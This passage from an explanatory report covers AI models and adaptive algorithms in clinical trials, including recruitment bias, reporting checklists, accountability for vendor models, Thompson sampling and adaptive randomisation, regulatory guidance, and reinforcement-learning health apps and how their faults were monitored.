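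Direct evidence of this from real drug trials is scarce. The closest well-documented case is the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which used predicted costs to judge patients' needs and underestimated those of Black patients. A recruitment model that used past spending or referrals as a sign of need could repeat the error. A model that searches doctors' notes could also miss eligible people who rarely see a doctor, because their sparse records may make them appear not to meet criteria that nobody checked.

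There is better evidence that models speed up recruitment. Unlu, Varugheese and colleagues (2025) randomised 4,476 patients at one US health system to be screened for a heart failure trial either by staff alone or by staff using a language model. Staff using the model identified 458 eligible patients and enrolled 35, while staff working alone identified 284 and enrolled 19. These enrolment numbers are too small to show whether the model favoured any group.

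Algorithms can also widen access to trials. Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) used records of people with advanced lung cancer to work out which entry criteria in past trials had made little difference to the results. Dropping those criteria would have roughly doubled the number of eligible patients on average. Staff who recruit by hand also have habits and blind spots, so it is fair to compare the people a model finds with the people staff would have found. Trial teams can do this with little extra work by recording everyone the model screened and the reason for each rejection, and having staff review a random sample of the rejected patients.

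### What trial reports must disclose

Two checklists tell researchers what to publish about AI in a trial. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which researchers write before the trial, and adds 15 items to the general SPIRIT checklist. CONSORT-AI covers the report of the results and adds 14 items to CONSORT. Both date from September 2020. Under CONSORT-AI, authors should state:

- which version of the algorithm they used and what it was for;
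- how they obtained the input data and dealt with missing or poor data;
- what the output was, how people used it and what expertise they needed;
- what errors the model made, or why nobody analysed them;
- whether others can get access to the model or its code, and on what terms.

The last item lets a company keep its code secret as long as it says so.

Compliance with the CONSORT-AI reporting checklist has improved. Plana and colleagues (2022) reviewed 41 randomised trials of machine-learning tools and found none that met every item. Thirty-eight included no analysis of the model's errors, and only 11 reported participants' race or ethnicity. Many of those trials began before the checklist existed, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 trials published after the checklist and found that the typical report met 90% of the items. The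 reports often omitted the algorithm's version and whether others could obtain it. Without the version, readers cannot tell whether a later product is the one the trial tested. Only ten of the 65 reports mentioned using the checklist, and three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it.

The checklists also miss most of the uses in this section, because they were written for trials in which the AI is the treatment or test under study. A drug trial that uses a model to find patients or grade biopsies still has to report its entry criteria and how it measured outcomes, but the AI items do not formally apply. Sponsors could easily adopt the items on model version, missing data and errors anyway, and journals could ask them to.

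### Who answers for a vendor's secret model

The sponsor, usually the drug company, is responsible to the regulator for the trial. Under US rules it can transfer duties to a contract research organisation, but only in writing, and any duty not covered by the document stays with the sponsor. EU law also lets sponsors delegate tasks, but they remain responsible. Under the international guideline on good clinical practice, they should also oversee their service providers. A sponsor therefore can't defend a biased result by saying that it bought the software and never saw how it worked.

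Others may also be answerable. In the FDA's example of the drug with a dangerous reaction, suppose a participant is sent home because the model's result was wrong. The sponsor would have to justify the model to the FDA. The investigator, the doctor running the trial at that hospital, is responsible for the participant's medical care and may have to explain why nobody questioned the result. The vendor would be answerable to the sponsor under their contract, and perhaps to the participant in court.

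For a high-risk model, the FDA draft may call for the architecture, parameters and training data, and the EMA paper says companies should make similar material available for assessment. A sponsor whose vendor won't share this information can't complete step 4. The sponsor could reduce the model's influence enough that the regulator asks for less detail, or choose another vendor.

The arrangement for AIM-NASH is better, at least for tools that many companies will use. PathAI submitted its evidence directly to the regulators, so they could examine the model, and drug companies can rely on the resulting qualification without seeing the code. Drug companies keep some responsibility, because the EMA expects both them and the tool's owner to account for later changes. But qualification is slow. PathAI received advice from the EMA in 2021, applied in June 2023 and received the final opinion in 2025.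 A contract is more realistic for a recruitment model that one company will use in one trial. The contract should fix the model's version and give the regulator confidential access to whatever the vendor will not show the sponsor.

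## Algorithms that learn during a trial

Before a pivotal trial begins, a company can fix the rule by which an algorithm will learn from the trial's participants, but it can't lock the algorithm itself, as it could a model that grades biopsies. In response-adaptive randomisation, the rule changes each new participant's chance of getting each treatment as outcomes come in, so the algorithm is part of the experiment. In a trial of a health app, a similar rule may determine when the app messages each participant, which makes the algorithm part of the treatment.

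### Thompson sampling for one patient

Most trials that compare two drugs give every participant a 50% chance of each. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, gives each drug a chance equal to the current probability that it is the better one. The software repeats four steps:

1. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate is before any results. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely.
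2. It combines the prior with the outcomes so far to get a posterior, an updated description for each drug.
3. It draws one success rate at random from each posterior and assigns the drug with the higher draw.
4. When the participant's outcome arrives, it updates that drug's posterior.

Suppose drug A has succeeded in 6 of 10 patients and drug B in 4 of 10. With a uniform prior, s successes and f failures give a posterior for the success rate p that is proportional to:

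p^s × (1 − p)^f

Statisticians call this distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1), so A has the posterior Beta(7, 5) and B has Beta(5, 7). A's average is 7/12, or 58%, with a 95% range from 31% to 83%. B's average is 42%, with a range from 17% to 69%. There is an 80% chance that A's true rate is higher than B's.

For patient 21, the software draws 0.51 from A's posterior and 0.58 from B's, so the patient gets B. At this stage about one patient in five would get B, so the trial keeps collecting data on it. The chance that A is better falls to 74% if B succeeds in patient 21 and rises to 85% if B fails.

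An 80% chance is weaker evidence than it sounds. If both drugs worked in exactly half of patients, two groups of ten would still differ by two or more successes in about half of all trials.

A reviewer who sees patient 21 get the drug that was behind may suspect that a doctor overrode the software. To check, the reviewer needs a decision record adapted to randomisation:

| Stored item | Entry for patient 21 | Why it matters |
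|---|---|---|
| Outcomes available at that moment | A: 6 of 10; B: 4 of 10 | Results that arrived later would change the posteriors |
| Prior | Uniform for both drugs | A different prior gives different posteriors |
| Rule and code version | Thompson sampling, version 1, no limits on the chances | A limit would change how often B is assigned |
| Computed chance | 80% for A | The final analysis may need it |
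| Seed and order of draws | Seed 4127; A first, then B | Drawing in the other order could reverse the assignment |
| Drug assigned and drug given | B; B | A mismatch would reveal an override |

### How adapting can mislead

Changes in patients' recovery rates over time can make equally good drugs look different. Suppose drugs A and B are equally good, but recovery rises from 40% in the first half of a trial to 60% in the second because hospital care improves. The first 100 patients are split evenly. A happens to be ahead, so the algorithm gives A to 80 of the next 100 patients and B to 20. At these rates, 68 of A's 130 patients recover (52%), compared with 32 of B's 70 (46%). The gap exists only because a larger share of A's patients arrived after care had improved.

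A larger trial doesn't prevent this. When two drugs are equally good, the software's computed chance that A is better is about as likely to be 90% as 50%, however many patients' results it uses. A trial ten times the size could drift to the same 80:20 split, and the 6-point gap would then usually be statistically significant.

Unequal groups also make a comparison less precise for the same total number of patients, because the uncertainty depends mostly on the smaller group. If 160 of 200 patients get A and 40 get B, the result is only as precise as that of an equally split trial of 128 patients. With a 180 to 20 split, an equally split trial would need only 72 patients to match it.

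Repeated checks are a third source of error, as they are for software updates. Testing at the 5% level after each of five batches of patients, and stopping at the first significant result, gives about a 14% chance of a false positive.

Statisticians have remedies for all of these problems, though these make trials somewhat less flexible. Trials usually begin with a period of equal randomisation, so that a handful of early results can't dominate, and then limit how far the allocation chances can move. One method takes the square root of each drug's probability and rescales, which turns 80:20 into about 67:33. In a trial with several new drugs, the designers can reserve a fixed share of patients for the control group.

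To account for changes over time, the analyst can compare patients only with others from the same period. In the example, recovery is 40% for both drugs in the first half and 60% for both in the second, so the false gap disappears. The analyst can also use a re-randomisation test, keeping the patients' outcomes and order of arrival fixed, rerunning the allocation software thousands of times, and counting how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the one observed. This is possible only if the trial has kept the software and its settings.

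### The ECMO trial and I-SPY 2

In 1985 Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a trial of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood, in newborns with severe lung failure. They chose each baby's treatment with a "play-the-winner" rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. After each outcome, the doctors add a ball for the treatment the baby received if the baby survived, or for the other treatment if the baby died.

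The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second, who had a one-in-three chance of conventional care, received it and died, so ECMO now had three of the four balls. The other ten babies all received ECMO and survived, so the trial ended with 11 survivors out of 11 on ECMO and one death out of one on conventional care.

An ordinary exact test on those figures gives a p-value of 1/12, or about 8%, and statisticians argued for years about the right analysis. The result rested on a single control patient, who might have died on either treatment. Doctors in Boston then ran another trial. Before randomisation stopped, four of ten babies had died on conventional care and none of nine on ECMO. A British trial in the 1990s with equal randomisation settled the question. In that trial, 30 of 93 babies died in the ECMO group and 54 of 92 in the conventional group.

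The Michigan trial reached the right answer in a way that convinced too few people. Its designers wanted to spare babies the worse treatment, but the two later trials assigned 102 more babies to it. Britain might have wanted its own trial anyway, given the cost of ECMO, but stronger evidence in 1985 would have made a British trial harder to justify.

I-SPY 2, an American breast cancer trial that began in 2010, adapts with more safeguards. It is a platform trial, which tests several treatments under one standing protocol and adds or drops them over time. Most patients get a new drug alongside chemotherapy before surgery, and the algorithm is more likely to assign them a drug that has done well against their subtype of cancer. About a fifth get standard treatment, however well the new drugs are doing. A drug leaves the trial as a success once its predicted chance of succeeding in a 300-patient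 confirmatory trial reaches 85%.

One such drug was neratinib. The trial assigned 115 patients to it and compared them with 78 controls. In the subtype where it did best, the estimated share of patients with no invasive cancer left at surgery was 56%, against 33% for controls. The ranges were wide, at 37% to 73% for neratinib and 11% to 54% for controls. Unlike the ECMO trial, I-SPY 2 had a real control group and was choosing drugs for further testing, which could still reveal a mistake before approval.

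### FDA guidance and ICH E20

The FDA's current guidance for drug trials is *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, which it finalised in November 2019. The agency asks companies to plan adaptations in advance, use simulation where formulas can't give the error rates, and restrict access to interim comparisons between groups. It does not expect response-adaptive randomisation to raise the false-positive rate if the analysis suits the design.

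*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a newer and more cautious international text. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common guidelines, endorsed it as a draft for consultation on 25 June 2025, and the FDA published it that September. The FDA's page labels the draft "Not for implementation". Existing regional guidance stays valid until ICH agrees a final version.

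The draft E20 covers only changes that the company planned before the trial. The protocol has to describe the number and timing of interim analyses, the rule for each change and the method of final analysis. The company also has to justify using an adaptive design and compare it with simpler ones. In the draft, the main concern about response-adaptive randomisation is the effect of changes over time, and the company is asked for a specific plan to deal with them. One option is to change the assignment probabilities at only one or a few interim analyses, and to combine the results from each stage with weights fixed in advance. The draft discourages rules with no randomness, such as giving the next patient the same drug after every success, because doctors can predict the next assignment.

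Simulation means running the planned trial thousands of times on a computer with invented patients. The company sets the drug's effect to zero and counts how often the trial wrongly declares success, then repeats this for other recovery rates, dropout rates and speeds of enrolment. The draft suggests that estimating the false-positive rate may take 100,000 runs or more per scenario. With 1,000 runs, an estimated rate of 2.5% would be uncertain by about a percentage point, and with 100,000 by about a tenth of a point. The company should also supply any custom code and the random seed it starts from. No one can simulate every possible set of conditions, and the draft says designs that depend on simulation should come with extra justification.

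*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports drug companies' complaints that the draft guideline would require more justification for adaptive designs than for fixed ones. The complaint is fair for a single planned check that might stop a trial early, which the draft says may add little uncertainty, but it is weaker for an algorithm that changes the allocation after every patient.

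### What the data monitoring committee sees

Under the draft, the data monitoring committee should see unblinded interim results on benefit and harm for each treatment group. A separate group of statisticians, ideally from outside the company, prepares the reports. The committee should include at least one statistician who knows adaptive methods and should agree to the planned rules before the trial starts.

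Participants, doctors and the company should not see these comparisons. If doctors hear that a drug is doing badly, they may enrol fewer patients or different ones, and no later analysis can fully correct for that. The committee therefore sends the company a recommendation, usually without the numbers behind it. If the committee recommends stopping early, it may share enough results for the company to decide.

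An adaptive allocation alone can reveal the result. In the earlier example, anyone who knows the rule and learns that the next patient has an 80% chance of A also knows that A is ahead. The draft therefore says the software should change the chances without involving the company, and allows a trial to keep details of the rule in a restricted document. This works less well when doctors can see which drug each patient gets, because doctors at a hospital where eight of the last ten patients got A can guess that A is ahead.

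The company's marketing application should include the committee's minutes, the interim results, the changes made and any departures from the plan. For an algorithm that updates often, it would also make sense for the committee to see a chart of the allocation probabilities over time, since a sudden jump might be caused by a software fault.

### Oralytics and HeartSteps

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which software tries actions, observes a reward and gradually favours the actions that worked. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each had a toothbrush with sensors and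 took part for 70 days.

Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt before the person's usual brushing time. It used the time of day, recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. The reward was based on brushing quality, measured in seconds, with a penalty for prompts likely to make later ones less effective. Every Sunday the software updated a single model shared by all participants, using a form of Thompson sampling that kept the chance of a prompt above 0% and below 100%.

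Pooling all participants' data made little difference when Trella and colleagues reran the trial in simulation. The shared model gave an average of 69.7 seconds of good brushing, compared with 69.4 for a separate model per person. They concluded that pooling was worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds has little clinical value.

The researchers also tested whether the algorithm had really learned anything. They simulated the trial 500 times, assuming that prompts had no effect in a given situation, and compared the results with the real algorithm's estimates. The algorithm had learned that prompts helped in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app. In a similar morning situation, after more prompts, its growing confidence looked just as convincing on a chart, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance.

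Learning was introduced more gradually in HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks. Its first trial sent suggestions at random with fixed probabilities, and the results informed the algorithm for the second, according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026). The second trial used Thompson sampling to decide five times a day whether to send a suggestion to people with mildly raised blood pressure. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) gives early figures for eight participants, whose average step count in the half hour after each decision was 125 higher than in their first week, when the app sent no suggestions. There was no comparison group, so the increase could be due to the novelty of the app or a change in the weather.

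*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* gives better evidence that such algorithms can help. It reports a different trial, with 7,711 participants in four groups. In the first month, daily steps rose by 676 in the reinforcement-learning group and by 390 in the control group. In the second month, the increases over baseline were 490 and 289, so the advantage shrank from 286 steps to 201.

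### Faults, fallbacks and what researchers could reconstruct

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) uses "algorithm fidelity" for the duties to protect participants and keep the data fit for later analysis. It sorts faults by urgency. Red faults threaten participants or the data, for instance when someone gets far too many prompts. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising. Green faults need only a written note so that analysts can allow for them.

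A fallback method, chosen before the trial, takes over when the algorithm fails. Each morning, the Oralytics software prepared a schedule for the next 70 days, so a phone that lost contact could follow the last schedule it had. If the software couldn't build a personalised schedule, it sent each prompt with 50% probability. It stored damaged data but did not learn from them.

| Fault in Oralytics | Participants affected | What happened next |
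|---|---|---|
| Algorithm went offline for two days, twice | 23, then 24 | Phones used their last schedule |
| Algorithm couldn't read its own database, three times | 1, 1 and 5 | Software sent prompts with a 50% chance |
| Data on app use didn't arrive, twice | 1 each time | Software left the affected data out of learning |
| Another program stopped waiting for schedules | Some received blank schedules | Staff noticed, and engineers fixed it the next working day |

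The blank schedules counted as a green fault because the algorithm itself had worked. A participant with a blank schedule got no prompts whichever program had failed, so a trial should grade faults by their effect on people.

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a fault in MiWaves, a trial of an app to help 122 young adults use less cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm didn't receive the updated list and gave some people assignments meant for others. Engineers fixed this within a day. The harm was small because the assignments were for message prompts, but the same fault in a drug trial could be dangerous.

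The Oralytics software saved each situation, action and reward, the probability of sending each prompt, the random seeds and the code versions. Analysts need the probabilities because they often weight each observation by one divided by the probability of the action taken. If the software sent a prompt with an 80% probability, the observation's weight is 1.25. If an unrecorded fallback had cut that probability to 50%, the correct weight would be 2, and using 1.25 would bias the result.

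The records were good enough to rerun the algorithm and test whether it had learned, but only for 72 of the 79 participants, because an engineering fault had caused the other seven people's data to be saved incorrectly. The team also could not explain why the algorithm had lost contact with its database. The published fault log misdates several faults to November and December 2024, months after the trial ended; the correct year is presumably 2023.

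### Who bears the risk of early allocations

Response-adaptive randomisation treats early and late participants differently. The first 20 patients in the example had an even chance of getting the worse drug, and their results made later patients more likely to get the better one. Patients therefore gain by enrolling late, but those who are very ill may be unable to wait. If a trial opens first in hospitals that mainly serve one community, that community bears more of the early risk.

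Chien and colleagues note that adaptive designs may be more ethical than fixed ones but can create new ethical problems. They say that how to balance learning against immediate benefit fairly needs more attention. They also note that women have more adverse drug reactions than men, yet few trials explore differences between the sexes. An algorithm that shifts patients towards the treatment that appears to work better could leave even less data on these differences.

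Suppose drug A cures 60% of the majority and 40% of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients, while drug B does the reverse. Overall, A cures 58% and B cures 42%, so an algorithm with one shared model will favour A for everyone. If 80% of patients get A, a trial of 200 would give A to about 16 minority patients and B to four. Most minority patients would get the drug that works less well for them, and four patients on B would be too few to reveal the mistake. A separate model for each group could avoid this, but the minority's model would learn slowly because the group is small.

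In *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Klein, Hüyük and colleagues (2025) propose a two-stage design that gathers more data on small or unusual patient groups. The first stage recruits and randomises patients in the usual way, and the test of whether the drug works uses only those patients. The second stage recruits patients whose response a model predicts with the least certainty, who often come from these groups. The aim is a good rule for deciding who should get the drug after approval, judged partly by how well it serves the worst-off group.

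They tested the design on records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between people. Each simulated trial had 400 patients and used a low and a high dose of warfarin in place of two different drugs. The scores below are the share of patients for whom the resulting rule chose the right dose.

| Simulated design | All patients | Worst-off group by race or sex | Trials that passed the test |
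|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomised trial | 0.72 | 0.46 | 100% |
| Two stages, second assigned by the current rule | 0.76 | 0.57 | 100% |
| Two stages, second assigned at random | 0.75 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Recruiting by uncertainty almost from the start | 0.75 | 0.57 | 20% |

Recruiting different people seems to explain most of the gain, since random assignment in the second stage did almost as well as following the current rule. A regulator could therefore get most of the benefit while keeping randomisation throughout. The ordinary first stage is needed because without it few trials could prove that the treatment worked (last row).

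The simulations assumed that outcomes arrive immediately and that suitable patients are available to recruit, which is rarely true. A shorter first stage also makes it harder to detect a real effect. In a test on invented data, the two-stage design passed less often than an ordinary trial when it switched after 7 of 30 rounds, but always passed when it switched after 15. The design also raises an ethical concern because it gives small groups better evidence by asking more people from those groups to take part in research.

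### Whether equal randomisation is better

Many statisticians think equal randomisation is fairer and simpler than adaptive randomisation. Everyone has the same chance of each treatment, nobody gains by waiting to enrol, and the analysis doesn't depend on complicated software. The trial can stop if early results are strong, and weak early results are a poor reason to treat the next patient differently.

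The choice also affects patients outside the trial. Suppose A cures 60% of patients and B, the current treatment, cures 40%. A trial that split 200 patients equally between A and B would have about 100 treatment failures. An adaptive trial that gave A to 70% of the 200 would have about 92. But it would need about 238 patients to produce equally precise results, and would then have about 110 failures.

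That comparison is biased against the adaptive trial, because the extra 38 people would be ill whichever trial was run. If they were given A after the equal trial ended, about 15 of them would still not be cured. That would make 115 failures among the same 238 people, about five more than in the adaptive trial.

But recruiting 38 more patients takes time. If only one patient in 50 with the disease joins the trial, about 1,860 others will be treated while the trial recruits those 38. If those others get B instead of A, about 370 fewer of them will be cured. For a common disease, an equal trial probably helps more people because it gives an answer sooner. Adapting is easier to justify when a disease is so rare that most patients are in the trial, or when there are many treatments to compare and the trial can drop the poor ones early.

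For a health app, learning may be the feature under test, so keeping the chances equal for everyone would remove it. Researchers can still randomise people equally between the learning version and one that sends messages at fixed times, much as the exercise trial did. They can also collect data with fixed chances first, as the latest HeartSteps trial does in heart patients. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) reports that the trial sends each walking suggestion with a 50% chance, and that the results will help set up the learning algorithm for the next trial.
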